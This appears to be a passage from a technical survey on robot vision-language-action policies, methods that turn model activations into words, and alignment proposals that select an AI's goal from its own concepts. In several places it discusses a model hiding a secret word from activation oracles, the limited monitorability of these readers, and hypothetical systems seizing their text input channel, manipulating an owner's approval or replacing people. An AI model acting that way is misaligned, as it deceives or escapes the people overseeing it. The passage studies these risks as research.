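Blocking the direct route more than doubled the number of correct reaches. Damage can't easily explain that improvement, though it could explain why the first cut made things worse. The route through the image guided the hand to the object, while the direct route pulled it back to where the object used to be. With the objects in their familiar places, both routes led to the same spot, so π0.5 reached the right object in 199 of 200 runs without the direct route.

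In a further test, the two routes received different instructions. When the image patches received no instruction and the action module received one for an object from another task, the gripper closed at that object's old location in all 50 runs. With no instruction on either route, it did so in 30.

### Habits of the scene and habits of the word

The direct route and GR00T N1.6's response to "red", described earlier, are examples of a word triggering a memorised movement. In other policies the scene triggers the movement, and the word has little effect. Zhang and colleagues separated the two cases by keeping the scene unchanged and naming an object that was not where it had stood in its own recordings. OpenVLA-OFT and TurboVLA each went to the location of the scene's usual target in all 100 runs, and SmolVLA did so in 167 of 200. π0 went to the place where the newly named object had stood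 in its own recordings in 197 of 200 runs, π0-FAST in 191 and π0.5 in 157. Hardly any run ended at the named object, so counting successes would have given all six policies nearly the same score.

Chen and colleagues classified 381 runs of π0.5 on altered tasks by what the arm did. In 69% of the runs, it carried out a movement it had learned for the original task, for another task, or a mixture of the two. Only 4% had no coherent movement. The robot still used vision to adjust its movements. In nine runs, the researchers swapped the objects and also shifted them. Each time, the word triggered a movement toward the named object's usual slot, and the robot used its camera images to guide the hand to the shifted, wrong object that was now there.

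The studies differ on which habit dominates in π0.5. *Encoded but Not in Control* found that it went for the scene's usual item in 86.5% of trials in the Object suite. Zhang and colleagues used scenes from the same suite, but mostly saw it go to where the named item had stood in the recordings. The suite's layout accounts for part of this difference. Its recordings keep the target at one of only two locations, each used for five of the ten items. The newly named item's old location may therefore be where the usual item now stands, so a policy that goes to that location because of the word would seem to be following the scene.

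But the item lists in the two papers imply that this happens in only two of every five swaps, too few to explain the results. In the other three, a policy that followed the word would have gone for a third item, and almost no trials in *Encoded but Not in Control* ended that way. The papers scored attempts differently and may have used different copies of the model. π0.5 showed both habits in Zhang and colleagues' own runs, going to the scene's usual location in 36 of 200. Which habit the model follows probably depends on the scene and on which cue predicted the movement during training.

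### Changing the balance

If one route helps and the other hurts, it makes sense to strengthen the first and weaken the second. π0.5 refines each movement in small steps, and at every step its action module computes a correction, v. Zhang and colleagues compute the correction twice more, with each route blocked in turn, and use

guided v = v + 5 × (v − v without the image route) − (v − v without the direct route)

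Here they block the image route only for the main camera and the nouns. The guidance that Fang and colleagues tested amplifies every effect of the instruction, including its pull towards old locations, so it can make the robot less accurate. For the alphabet soup, it reduced correct reaches from 21 to 5 in 50 runs, and in most of the other runs the robot reached for the butter, which stood in the soup's old place.

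In the Object suite, after objects had moved, adjusting the two routes separately raised π0.5's success rate from 16.6% to 40.8%, while the older guidance left it at 16.4%. On the original tasks, success fell from 96.7% to 95.2% with the separate adjustments and to 87.7% with the older guidance. The correction did not help with the barbecue sauce, because in π0.5 that name doesn't single out the bottle in the image, leaving no useful signal to amplify. On Fang and colleagues' instruction swaps, it was no better than the older guidance, with 18.2% success against 17.9%. All these tests were in simulation. The researchers chose the factor of 5 partly using starting positions that they later tested, but success still rose from 13.9% to 28.2% on episodes without that overlap.

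Chen and colleagues achieved more by retraining the policy on recordings in which the same instruction requires different movements in different scenes, training on the matching pairs together. On a real arm, success with objects in new positions rose from 3 of 40 attempts to 35 of 40, with 400 recordings in each case. The scenes in a pair have to look different. In an early version, the researchers mirrored each scene from front to back, which left the main landmarks in similar parts of the image, and success on the original tasks fell from 94% to 24%.

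### Newer and closed robots

These experiments used open models, usually after a final round of training on a small set of recordings. That final round may cause much of the problem, since it reorganised π0.5's internal states around scenes. A robot trained on more varied data might show these failures less often, or not at all.

Differences between generations of models partly support the same conclusion. In the vision-language model from which the π models start, attention from an object's name follows the object when someone moves it. Zhang and colleagues found that π0 had lost this ability during its general robot training, before it had seen any LIBERO recordings, whereas π0.5 kept it. After the final training, a moved object received 6.4 times the average attention from its name in π0.5 and 0.8 times in π0. Yet GR00T N1.7, which is newer than the version that confused "red" with "down",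 still went for the usual object in 94% of real trials. The world-action models FastWAM and LingBot-VA, which learn to predict video, did no better than the VLAs, and Guo and colleagues report that Motus, another world-action model, failed at spatial instructions once the objects had changed places.

The percentages in these studies are therefore weak evidence about a system such as Gemini Robotics 2.5. Probes, patching and masking require access to a network's internal states, and usually only the developer of a closed model has that access. But anyone with the robot can test whether the instruction controls what it does. Suppose the mug stood on the left and the bowl on the right in all the training recordings, and most of them showed the mug going to the shelf. A tester can leave the mug where it was, move the bowl to the back of the table, put a jug in the bowl's old place and ask for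 the bowl. An arm that ignores the instruction and repeats the usual action for the scene will take the mug, and one that has memorised a movement for "bowl" will take the jug.

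## Describing a machine's internal states in human words

Moving the objects and then asking the robot for the bowl shows what controls the arm, but not what the network represented while the arm moved. A probe can recover part of that, but only if someone lists the possible answers in advance. An *activation reader* is any method that turns a model's internal state into human words. The newest ones write whole sentences, so their output isn't limited to a preset list.

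Researchers built these readers for language models. In this work, an *activation* usually means the few thousand numbers at one word's position in one layer, a tiny part of the model's internal state.

### From numbers to English and back

A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) describes an activation in English and tests the description by rebuilding the activation from it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, presented the method at Anthropic in May 2026. It needs three copies of one language model. The *target* is the copy under study, and its weights stay fixed. The *verbalizer* turns an activation into text, and the *reconstructor* turns text into an activation. Each round of training works as follows:

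1. The target processes some text, and the software copies the activation h from one position, typically in a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network.
2. The verbalizer receives a fixed request to describe an activation, with h in the place where one word's embedding would normally go. It writes a few short passages, z.
3. The reconstructor receives only z and computes a rebuilt activation, ĥ.
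4. Training adjusts the reconstructor to bring ĥ closer to h. It also makes the verbalizer more likely to write the kinds of description that led to small errors.

The usual score is the share of the variation among activations that survives the round trip:

variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always returned h̄, whatever the description, would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Anthropic's NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

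This score does not reward descriptions for being readable or true. In some early runs, the descriptions degenerated into garbled text while the score rose. The researchers therefore first train both networks on examples. Claude Opus 4.5 reads the beginning of a text and writes a summary of what a language model would probably be tracking at the point where the text breaks off. The verbalizer and reconstructor then learn to convert between these summaries and the target's activations at that point, which already gives a score of 0.3 to 0.4. The descriptions therefore get their initial vocabulary from Claude's guesses about the activations, made without access to them.

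That vocabulary seems to keep its ordinary meaning during the later training. When the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts or translated them into French, the score fell only slightly, so the reconstructor wasn't relying much on a code hidden in the wording.

In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of that line, before the model wrote the next, the descriptions already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse" and adjusting related words. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activation. The model then often ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house", though the intervention worked only about half the time.

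NLAs have also led to discoveries that researchers could check by other means. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes a test in which an AI auditor had to find out why a deliberately mistrained model behaved oddly. The auditor succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with an NLA and in less than 3% without one. However, the verbalizer started as a copy of the mistrained model, so some of what it wrote may have come from its own weights rather than the activation.

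The descriptions also contain false claims. One description of the rhyme included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the rate of false claims substantial, and further training did not lower it. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and a claim that came up at several neighbouring positions was more likely to be true. An instruction to fetch the red mug depends on specific details, which are the least reliable part of these descriptions.

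### Readers that answer questions

An *activation oracle* is a language model that receives activations together with a question about them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained theirs on about a million examples with known answers. In some, the target had instructions to talk like a pirate, for instance, and the question concerned its tone. Others asked yes-or-no questions about a text, or asked for the words just before or after the activation. To insert an activation v, the software adds it to the oracle's own state r at a placeholder in the question:

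new r = r + ‖r‖ × v/‖v‖

The added vector takes its direction from the target and its length from the oracle, which keeps the numbers in a range the oracle can handle.

The hardest tests concerned things the target had learned but did not write. Copies of Gemma-2-9B had learned to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without using it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that inspects internal states. Other targets had learned facts about invented people, such as their favourite foods, and the oracle received only activations from a sentence with the person's name. It answered correctly about 14% of the time for open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5.

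A question lets a user ask an oracle about one thing directly, but the oracle can also base its answer on hints in the question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that rewording a question changed the scores by up to ten points. An NLA receives the same request every time, so its output can't depend on such hints.

Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested whether anyone could tell an oracle's right answers from its wrong ones. A confidence score is *calibrated* if, for example, answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The researchers gave four oracles 6,000 secret-word questions each and estimated confidence in several ways, including asking the oracle for a number from 0 to 100, and asking the same question twenty times and counting how often the most common answer came up.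 The table also shows the results when the oracle had to choose from a list of the 20 possible words.

| Target model | Correct in free text | Correct from a list | Calibration error, stated number | Calibration error, repeated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% | 58 points | 6 points |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% | 75 points | 15 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% | 78 points | 18 points |
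| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% | 56 points | 13 points |

The oracles' stated confidence didn't show which answers were right. The oracle for Gemma-2-9B wrote "100" almost every time, and the one for Qwen3.6-27B gave higher numbers, on average, when it was wrong. Most wrong answers in free text were generic words like "secret" or "password". Given a list of possible words, the oracle often found the right one in the same activations, and the more confident half of its answers was right at least nine times in ten. Someone checking whether a robot's network represents the mug, the bowl or the jug could write such a list, but an auditor looking for a hidden goal usually can't.

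Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that training an oracle on the model it has to read can make it worse at finding what that model hides. They trained copies of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words, then trained an oracle on each copy's activations. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on the original model named the hidden word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on a copy that hid a different word did so 71% of the time, and those trained on a copy that hid the same word only 35%. When a copy hid both "leaf" and "moon", the oracle trained on the "leaf" copy still tended to miss "leaf" and find "moon", and the one trained on the "moon" copy did the opposite. The differences were smaller for copies that had learned to refuse questions about the hidden word.

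A probe could still read the missing word from the oracle's internal states, so the oracle represented the word but didn't write it. Undoing the training in six of the middle layers partly restored the answers. Bersia and Gaintseva don't identify the exact cause. The oracle may learn to ignore a concept that is present in all the training activations, because such a concept never helps to tell one answer from another. If so, an oracle trained on a robot that always works around the same red mug might fail to mention the mug.

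### What a reconstruction score can't certify

Denamganaï proved in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (October 2026) that no reconstruction score can guarantee that people will understand a natural language autoencoder's descriptions correctly. In an example with invented numbers, a robot's activation is (1, 0) when its camera shows a mug and (0, 1) when it shows a bowl, and both are equally common. The verbalizer describes each activation with one word, "mug" or "bowl", and the reconstructor uses that word to produce a close copy of the activation. If the verbalizer swaps the two words and the reconstructor swaps them back before it starts, the reconstruction score stays the same, but people reading the descriptions will mistake mugs for bowls and bowls for mugs.

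| Activation | Original description | Description after the swap | Rebuilt activation, both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), a mug | "mug" | "bowl" | (0.9, 0.1) |
| (0, 1), a bowl | "bowl" | "mug" | (0.1, 0.9) |

The squared error is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02 in every row. The average activation is (0.5, 0.5), and each activation lies at a squared distance of 0.5 from it, so both versions explain 1 − 0.02/0.5 = 96% of the variance. But a person who reads the descriptions is always right with the original version and always wrong after the swap.

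The general proof is just as short. Let V be the verbalizer, R the reconstructor and σ any relabelling that never gives two texts the same new text. The relabelled verbalizer writes σ(V(h)), and the relabelled reconstructor applies σ⁻¹ before R:

R(σ⁻¹(σ(V(h)))) = R(V(h))

The swap leaves every rebuilt activation unchanged, along with any score that depends only on those activations. It resembles Putnam's swap, except that here people keep the ordinary meanings of the words and can look at the table, so they can catch the error.

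The proof shows that evidence for what the words mean has to come from somewhere other than the score. It doesn't imply that real NLAs use such codes. Their training starts from English summaries, and the paraphrasing tests would probably have exposed a large departure from English. An experiment by Zhang and Turner, which Denamganaï cites, shows how little the score may reveal in practice. They prepared one NLA with sensible summaries and another with implausible ones. After reconstruction training, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.70 and 0.68. A language model judged 7.6% of the first NLA's claims plausible, compared with 0.7% of the second's. The first NLA's figure had been 21% before reconstruction training began.

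### True accounts and close rivals

Denamganaï also measured how much a reader can learn from the descriptions, using publicly released NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B and more than 90 chatbot conversations per model. A language model wrote short true accounts of each conversation, then up to eight false versions of each account, each changing only one or two claims. One false version, for example, changed a story about shifting between realities to one about time travel. Another language model had to pick the true account, using either the NLA's description of one activation near the end of the conversation or the transcript.

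The score is the share of rivals that the true account beats. Since a true account can stand out even without evidence, Denamganaï also gave the judge a description from a different conversation and called the result the floor. The gain is the part of the remaining distance that the right evidence covers:

gain = (score − floor) / (1 − floor)

For Qwen, the descriptions scored 0.615 against a floor of 0.563, a gain of 12% of the possible improvement over the floor. For Gemma, the gain was about 25%. The transcript gave a gain of 99.7%, or 92% when the true account was reworded. The descriptions did much better when the rivals were true accounts of other conversations, scoring 0.857 for Qwen against a floor of about 0.5. A judge could therefore tell which conversation an activation came from, but learned little about which claims were true of that conversation. Training doesn't push the verbalizer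 to do better, because it never requires the verbalizer to rule out a false description close to the true one.

Some of this gap comes from the test. The transcript was bound to do well because a judge with access to it had already removed any rivals that it couldn't reject. For facts about the conversation, the transcript also sets an upper limit:

I(fact; description) ≤ I(fact; activation) ≤ I(fact; transcript)

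A probe applied directly to Qwen's activations gained only 17%, so many of the details may have been missing from the single activation, or hard to extract from it, before the verbalizer wrote anything.

That explanation doesn't apply to a further experiment, which tested whether a hint had changed a model's answer, something the transcript can't show. The models answered multiple-choice questions, some with a hint such as a professor's opinion, and Denamganaï asked the same questions without the hint to see whether the answer changed. A probe on the activation ranked an answer that the hint had caused above one that it hadn't 72% to 73% of the time for Qwen and 76% to 87% for Gemma, where guessing would give 50%. But none of the 465 descriptions for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned the hint, and they gave a judge a gain of at most 8%.

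An activation oracle for Gemma did no better on the hints, and its answers gave a gain of 19% against close rivals. However, Denamganaï only asked it to "Describe this text", and a direct question about the hint might have worked better. The experiments also cover only one position per conversation and two fairly small models, so Anthropic's NLAs for Claude may do better. Anthropic recommends reading the descriptions for themes and confirming anything important by other methods, which is consistent with these results.

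### New words for machine concepts

Some descriptions may go wrong because English has no word for what the network represents. GR00T's "red" worked more like "down", and an engineer who labelled the state "red" would have missed that. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that people and machines divide the world into different concepts, so people should coin words for the machines' concepts. Researchers who use a familiar word are more likely to find the human concept they were looking for. In 2017, for example, OpenAI found a unit in a network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and named it the "sentiment neuron". Calling it sentimentₘ, with m for machine, would remind readers that it probably differs from what people mean by sentiment.

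Hewitt and colleagues consider it impractical to rely on existing words, though they accept that a long description may be able to convey any concept. People who had to describe a house every time they mentioned one would find it hard to talk about houses, and they couldn't form words like "houseboat". Hewitt and colleagues also expect the concepts of systems that surpass people to diverge from ours, contrary to the objection that machines' concepts will converge on ours as models grow. They cite a study in which four top chess grandmasters learned concepts extracted from the chess program AlphaZero, which also shows that people can learn some machine concepts.

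Their method adds a word to a language model's vocabulary and trains only that word's embedding, using pairs of better and worse answers to prompts that contain it. All the other weights stay fixed, so the model behaves exactly as before whenever the word is absent. They tried three such words with Google's Gemma:

- *Length.* When asked to ensure that an answer had, say, 600 to 1,000 words, Gemma never complied. With a new word in place of "ensure", it complied far more often.
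- *Variety.* When asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, Gemma nearly always chose 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including the right one. A new word for variety raised that chance considerably.
- *Quality.* The researchers trained the word goodₘ on answers that Gemma itself had rated highly or poorly. Answers to requests for something "extremely goodₘ" got an average rating of 3.8 out of 5 from Gemma, and "extremely not goodₘ" got 3.2. One request for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely not goodₘ" produced a refusal on safety grounds.

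The words for length and variety convey human concepts to the machine. Only goodₘ conveys a machine concept to humans, and its effect was small. The refusal does suggest something about Gemma's standards that the English word "good" would have hidden, because Gemma often rated refusals among the lowest of its answers.

In a later paper, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) asked models to explain the new words they had learned. For a word trained on incorrect answers, a model wrote of "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". To check an explanation, the researchers put it into a prompt and measured whether it produced the same behaviour as the word. This test is stricter than a reconstruction score in one respect, because the model that receives the explanation hasn't learned a private code for it. But some explanations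 contained what the researchers call machine-only synonyms, which seem unrelated to people but affect the model similarly, so an explanation can pass the test even if people learn nothing from it.

### Activation readers and robots

No published experiments appear to apply an NLA or an activation oracle to a robot policy. Most studies of robots' internal states use probes and patching. *Encoded but Not in Control* also runs a policy's intermediate states through the policy's own output stage, which turns them into movements instead of words.

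*Says Left, Reaches Right* (Palnitkar and Kurdydyk, 2026) is the closest attempt. It applied the Jacobian lens, a method for reading from a network's activations which words it is about to produce, to a VLA called Galaxea G0.5. This model writes a short plan, then a token for the arm it will use, then its movements, all with the same weights. Editing what the lens read changed the named side in 88% of the plans that named one, but it changed the direction of none of the 35 reaches. The researchers redirected 60% of reaches by copying in the network's running memory of a prompt that named the other hand and also forcing the plan and the arm token to match. The plan's words depended mainly on attention, while the movements depended mainly on that memory, so an accurate reading of the words would not have been a reliable guide to what the arm would do.

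Designers can also build a robot model so that its plans are easier to put into words. *Fast-ThinkAct* (2026) trains a model to plan in a compressed numerical form, alongside a small language model that turns those plans into text. An NLA, by contrast, can only describe the states that the original training produced.

Reconstruction scores cause a similar problem in the codes that many VLAs use for movements. Designers usually train these codes to reproduce each movement as exactly as possible. Li, Jangir and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Reconstruction* that this loses information about verbs, because movements that people would describe with different verbs can be numerically close. They added a requirement that a fixed vision-language model be able to recover the instruction from the codes, and average success in simulation rose from 42.7% to 71.9%. The added requirement would penalise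 a code that swapped two verbs, because it compares the result with words that a person wrote.

Another obstacle is the amount of text an NLA has to generate. It writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every patch and word of the mug scene in a single layer would take some 130,000 tokens each time the robot looks at it. Engineers would have to choose a few positions to describe, and the hint experiment shows that a description can leave out what matters even at those positions.

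For the robot that always reached left, a useful description would have to distinguish "reaching for the red mug" from "reaching for whatever is on the left". These accounts differ in a single claim, and a judge could barely tell such accounts apart using an NLA's descriptions. But moving the mug shows which one is true, as removing the hint did for the language models. Researchers could use such trials to grade an activation reader before anyone relied on it.

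## Giving a machine a goal by selecting one of its own concepts

Some researchers hope to find the internal state of a machine that corresponds to a word and make that state the machine's goal, instead of turning the machine's states into words. In January 2024 Seth Herd, who works on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), called this approach *goals selected from learned knowledge*.

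The more common approach is reinforcement learning, which rewards good outcomes and leaves the network with whatever goal those rewards produce. Herd compares it to teaching an alien the meaning of "kindness" without a shared language. You could show the alien many scenes of people helping each other, but it might conclude that you meant something closer to charity. If you could read the alien's mind, you could wait until it thought of kindness and then signal that this was what you meant.

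Selecting a goal resembles the mind-reading method. The network first learns about the world in any way that works, such as predicting text or video, which gives it much more information than a single reward score. Engineers then pause the training, choose one of the concepts the network has learned, and make it the goal. Herd thinks this avoids the danger that a network trained on rewards learns some other goal that happened to earn them. The engineers could still choose badly, and the concept might not fit new situations.

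Charlie Steiner, another alignment researcher, questioned the contrast because reinforcement learning may also do little more than select among concepts a network already has. Training on recordings can do the same. GR00T started from a network trained on images and text, so it probably already connected "red" with the colour, but training on the robot recordings selected "down" instead.

### Byrnes's plan

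Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of future AI that would learn the way the human brain does, proposed one version in March 2023. He called it a mediocre plan and said he didn't know whether it would lead to a good future. The plan requires a system with a *world model*, which represents the situation and predicts what might happen, and a *value function*, which scores each thought or plan. The system acts on the plans that score well.

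Byrnes's analogy is a person whose greatest hero announces that the moon is wonderful. The person starts gazing at the moon, perhaps collects moon-themed cards, and would oppose a villain who planned to blow it up. Nobody had to teach these behaviours separately, because the liking for one concept spread to every thought that contains it. The plan tries to produce the same effect deliberately:

1. Train the system until its world model contains the concept "human flourishing", which it needs in order to understand people who use the phrase.
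2. Find the internal states that are active for this concept, for instance while the system watches videos in which characters say the words.
3. Check that these states really stand for human flourishing.
4. Edit the value function to give these states a very high value, and perhaps set the value of everything else to zero.
5. Let the system make plans and act on them.

As a simplification, Byrnes treats the value of a thought as a weighted average of the values of its parts:

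value(thought) = Σ wᵢvᵢ

Here vᵢ is the value of concept i, and wᵢ is its weight, or how large a part it plays in the thought. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "human flourishing" has a value of 10 and every other concept has a value of 0. If "human flourishing" has a weight of 0.4 in the thought of cooking dinner for a family, that thought scores 4. If it has a weight of 0.05 in the thought of stacking boxes in an empty warehouse, that thought scores 0.5, so the system cooks dinner.

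Recharging the battery would then have no value in itself, but a perfect planner would still recharge, because the thought "recharge, then cook dinner" includes flourishing. Byrnes suspects a real system would need to value useful steps directly. He suggests letting the old values fade while the system learns which steps serve the new goal. But the program would not distinguish means from ends, so the system might later pursue the useful steps at the expense of flourishing.

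The edit must also come after the system has learned the concept but before it is both willing and able to undermine its makers, and Byrnes can only hope that there is such a period.

He chose "human flourishing" over "I am being helpful" partly because of what he calls the first-person problem. Engineers can show a system people flourishing and record its internal states. To find the state for "I am being helpful", they would have to record the system while it is sincerely helpful, and they can't tell from its behaviour when that is. For the same reason, the state for "the mug is on the shelf" should be easier to find in a robot than the state for "I am doing what my owner asked".

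### The phrase or the thing

The states that become active when a character says "human flourishing" may represent a person saying those words, or even a person saying them in a video. If the engineers gave the concept of the spoken phrase a value of 10, a plan to play recordings of it all day might include that concept with a weight of 0.9 and score 9, while a happy dinner at which nobody said the words would score 0.

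Byrnes accepts that this could happen. His answer is to study the candidate states before editing anything, by looking at when they are active and what they connect to. Engineers could use scenes that separate the phrase from the thing, much as moving the red object exposed GR00T's mistake:

| Scene | A state for the phrase | A state for flourishing |
|---|---|---|
| A contented family eats dinner and nobody says the phrase | Inactive | Active |
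| A lonely, sick man reads the phrase aloud | Active | Weak or inactive |
| A guest at a happy party proposes a toast to "human flourishing" | Active | Active |
| An empty car park | Inactive | Inactive |

The first two scenes distinguish the two states. But the test rules out only the alternatives someone thought of, and a state for "people smiling" could pass in all four scenes. Activation readers may not help much, since they are least reliable when descriptions differ in a single detail. Byrnes adds that the system must also treat the real world as real and videos as videos. He thinks this might require some training in a robot body, which could put the project at a disadvantage against competitors who skip it.

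One reader of the plan objected that a system can't value something it can't distinguish from an imitation. On this view, someone who thinks the moon is a white disc overhead will protect a paper disc taped to the ceiling, and someone who can't tell a real smile from a forced one will end up caring about upturned lips. Byrnes replied that people can value things they can't perceive, such as the welfare of creatures too far away ever to affect them. He also distinguished having the wrong goal from having the right goal and being mistaken about how to achieve it. This distinction matters when repairing a robot, because a better camera may help if the robot wants to move the mug and mistakes a jar for it, but won't help if its goal isn't about mugs.

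Byrnes doesn't expect the system to fool itself on purpose, because it would judge any plan to do so by its current values, under which the paper disc isn't the moon. The same reader answered that people do this all the time, for instance when they call their avoidance of conflict a love of peace.

The concept may also split into several as the system learns more. Health, pleasure and freedom often go together today, so one concept can cover them all, but new technology might make it possible to increase one at the expense of the others. The system might also try to stop people from changing themselves with technology, because they would no longer resemble the humans in its concept. Byrnes has no way to control how the system would resolve such cases.

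### What editing internal states has achieved

No published robot experiment appears to have carried out Byrnes's plan. In principle, engineers could edit a concept in several parts of a system. If they strengthen "mug" in the policy, the arm may move towards the mug. If they raise its value in the value function, plans that involve the mug score higher. If they insert it into the world model, the system may predict a mug where there is none. Byrnes's plan edits the value function, but a VLA trained only to imitate recordings doesn't have one, so the robot experiments have mostly edited the policy.

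The patching experiments described earlier show that an edit's effect depends heavily on where it is made. An engineer who took "banana" from one of π0.5's later layers, where only a location remains, would have selected "on the left" instead. Other edits redirected the robot's hand but didn't get the new task done, or changed a robot's written plan but not its reaching movement.

Edits to language models, such as Anthropic's change to a planned rhyme, also work only part of the time. One researcher informally estimates that steering methods usually reach about 70% accuracy on behaviour outside the examples used to develop them. Even a more reliable edit of this kind would not give a machine a goal, because the change to the rhyme only had to last for one line, while a goal has to keep guiding the system in situations its makers never tested.

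### Redirecting a search

John Wentworth's *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022) proposes editing a different part of the machine, the process that searches for actions that lead to a goal. Wentworth assumes that a capable network will develop a general-purpose search, which can take any goal, and that interpretability, the study of what a network's internal states mean and do, has advanced far enough for engineers to find any concept they need. The engineers would find the search and connect it to their chosen concept.

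This would settle which goal the network pursues, but people would still have to choose the right goal. Wentworth guesses that "what the user intends" will be easier to express in a network's own concepts than "human values". The engineers might have to build the goal from several concepts and reconnect the search repeatedly as training changes the network. Wentworth would not rely on the method for a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong goal could be fatal.

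In the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, doubted that such a search would exist in the form Wentworth needs. A network that can perform 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten, but then most of the work is coming up with those ten. If a robot's habits produce ten ways to move the mug, setting its search to choose the best one for the bowl will not help.

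Wentworth answered that some of the shortcuts that make a search fast don't depend on the goal. A standard route-finding method, A* search, explores the point n with the lowest value of

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the distance travelled so far and h(n) is an estimate of the distance remaining. A robot that has to cross a kitchen can use the straight-line distance for h, which amounts to ignoring the furniture. If its destination changes from the shelf to the sink, the same rule gives a new estimate.

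Another commenter pointed out that the fastest programs use shortcuts made for one goal. The chess program Stockfish is very good at judging which moves lead to a win, but those judgements would be of little use if the goal were to have as many pawns as possible. Wentworth pointed to people, who can take on almost any task a job presents. Shah eventually accepted that a network could contain a search that kept setting its own subgoals after engineers replaced its overall goal, but still expected real systems to be more specialised.

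SHRDLU and the forklift each contained a search that people could redirect with a new command. A VLA such as π0.5, which mostly relies on learned movements when a task changes, may have no such search. If a robot uses a separate reasoning model to plan, that model is more likely to contain one.

### Goals written in words

A *language agent* is a program that calls a language model repeatedly to plan and carry out a task. *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe* argues that such agents are easier to align because their goals are stored as sentences that people can read. Engineers don't have to translate the goal into a reward or hope that training produces it. A robot whose reasoning model sends steps to a VLA works in a similar way. The owner can read "put the red mug on the shelf" in the plan, although the VLA may still pick up a bowl instead.

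*Natural language alignment* discusses the common objection that a short command can't contain enough information to specify what people want. The reply is that the language model's existing knowledge supplies the rest. Choosing one of a million known concepts takes only log₂ 1,000,000 ≈ 20 bits, whereas describing one to a system that lacked it would take far more. This reply works only if the model already has the intended concept and the words pick it out.

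*Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* recommends giving the machine the goal of following instructions and checking with people, so that they could correct mistakes without first settling what human values are. However, in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (May 2026), Byrnes argues that people's goals are partly undecided and easy to manipulate. He knows of no principled line between giving someone useful information and manipulating them. If a robot's goal were for its owner to approve of where the mug is, the robot could succeed by persuading the owner that the table is a good place for the mug.

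Steiner analysed a more direct way to turn words into goals in 2019. The proposal trains a single model on language and on what its sensors record, so that a sentence and the situation it describes produce similar lists of numbers. A sentence such as "human values are satisfied" then becomes a direction g, and the system prefers actions that lead to a state z with a high score:

score(z) = z · g

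Steiner hoped that language would steer the model away from alien concepts. An image classifier may learn to recognise dogs by the texture of their fur, and then misclassify a hairless dog or a fur coat. Training it to form a concept for the word "dog" pushes it to distinguish dogs from fur.

A commenter feared that the system could take control of the channel through which it receives text and fill it with "human values are satisfied". Steiner agreed that this was a serious problem if the model learned mainly from pairs of sentences and situations, because the most accurate way to predict the sentences is to model the keyboard they come from. He thought that learning the patterns shared by language and the world would work against this, since such a model should describe the takeover as a machine guarding its text channel, not as human values being satisfied. But he was unsure how much this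 would help with unlimited data and computing power.

Even without such tricks, a system that pushes the score as high as possible may reach situations where the words no longer match the numbers. This is an example of *Goodhart's law*, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once somebody optimises for it. Steiner also thought the model could learn to turn "Charlie wants to go to the gym" into sensible actions without learning how people want a machine to interpret their wishes in general. Shah was less worried about extremes, since understanding an instruction includes knowing not to carry it out literally regardless of the consequences. Shah thought it would be harder to get the system to act on that understanding.

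### If the machine's concepts are alien

Every form of the proposal needs a human concept, or something close to it, inside the machine. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth suggests that this is his main disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. Wentworth reconstructs the pessimistic case in an extreme form:

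1. People will build AI systems that pursue goals much more effectively than people can.
2. Human concepts will have no faithful translation into these systems' concepts, perhaps because a translation would be too long to fit in the system.
3. A system then can't have human values as its goal. It can't reliably follow instructions either, because it can't represent what the words mean.
4. If it aims to preserve "humans", it will use its own version of the concept, and may replace people with something that fits that version and costs less to keep.
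5. Methods for reading its internal states will find only rough correlations, which fail in new situations.
6. Sooner or later, a system will pursue its goal hard enough for the difference to be fatal.

Wentworth writes that a 99% chance of doom would be reasonable if this view were right, but gives it a weight of only about 10% to 20%. In a milder version, the translation exists but is very long, so engineers would have to be very precise to install it. Wentworth's work on natural latents tries to show when a short translation must exist.

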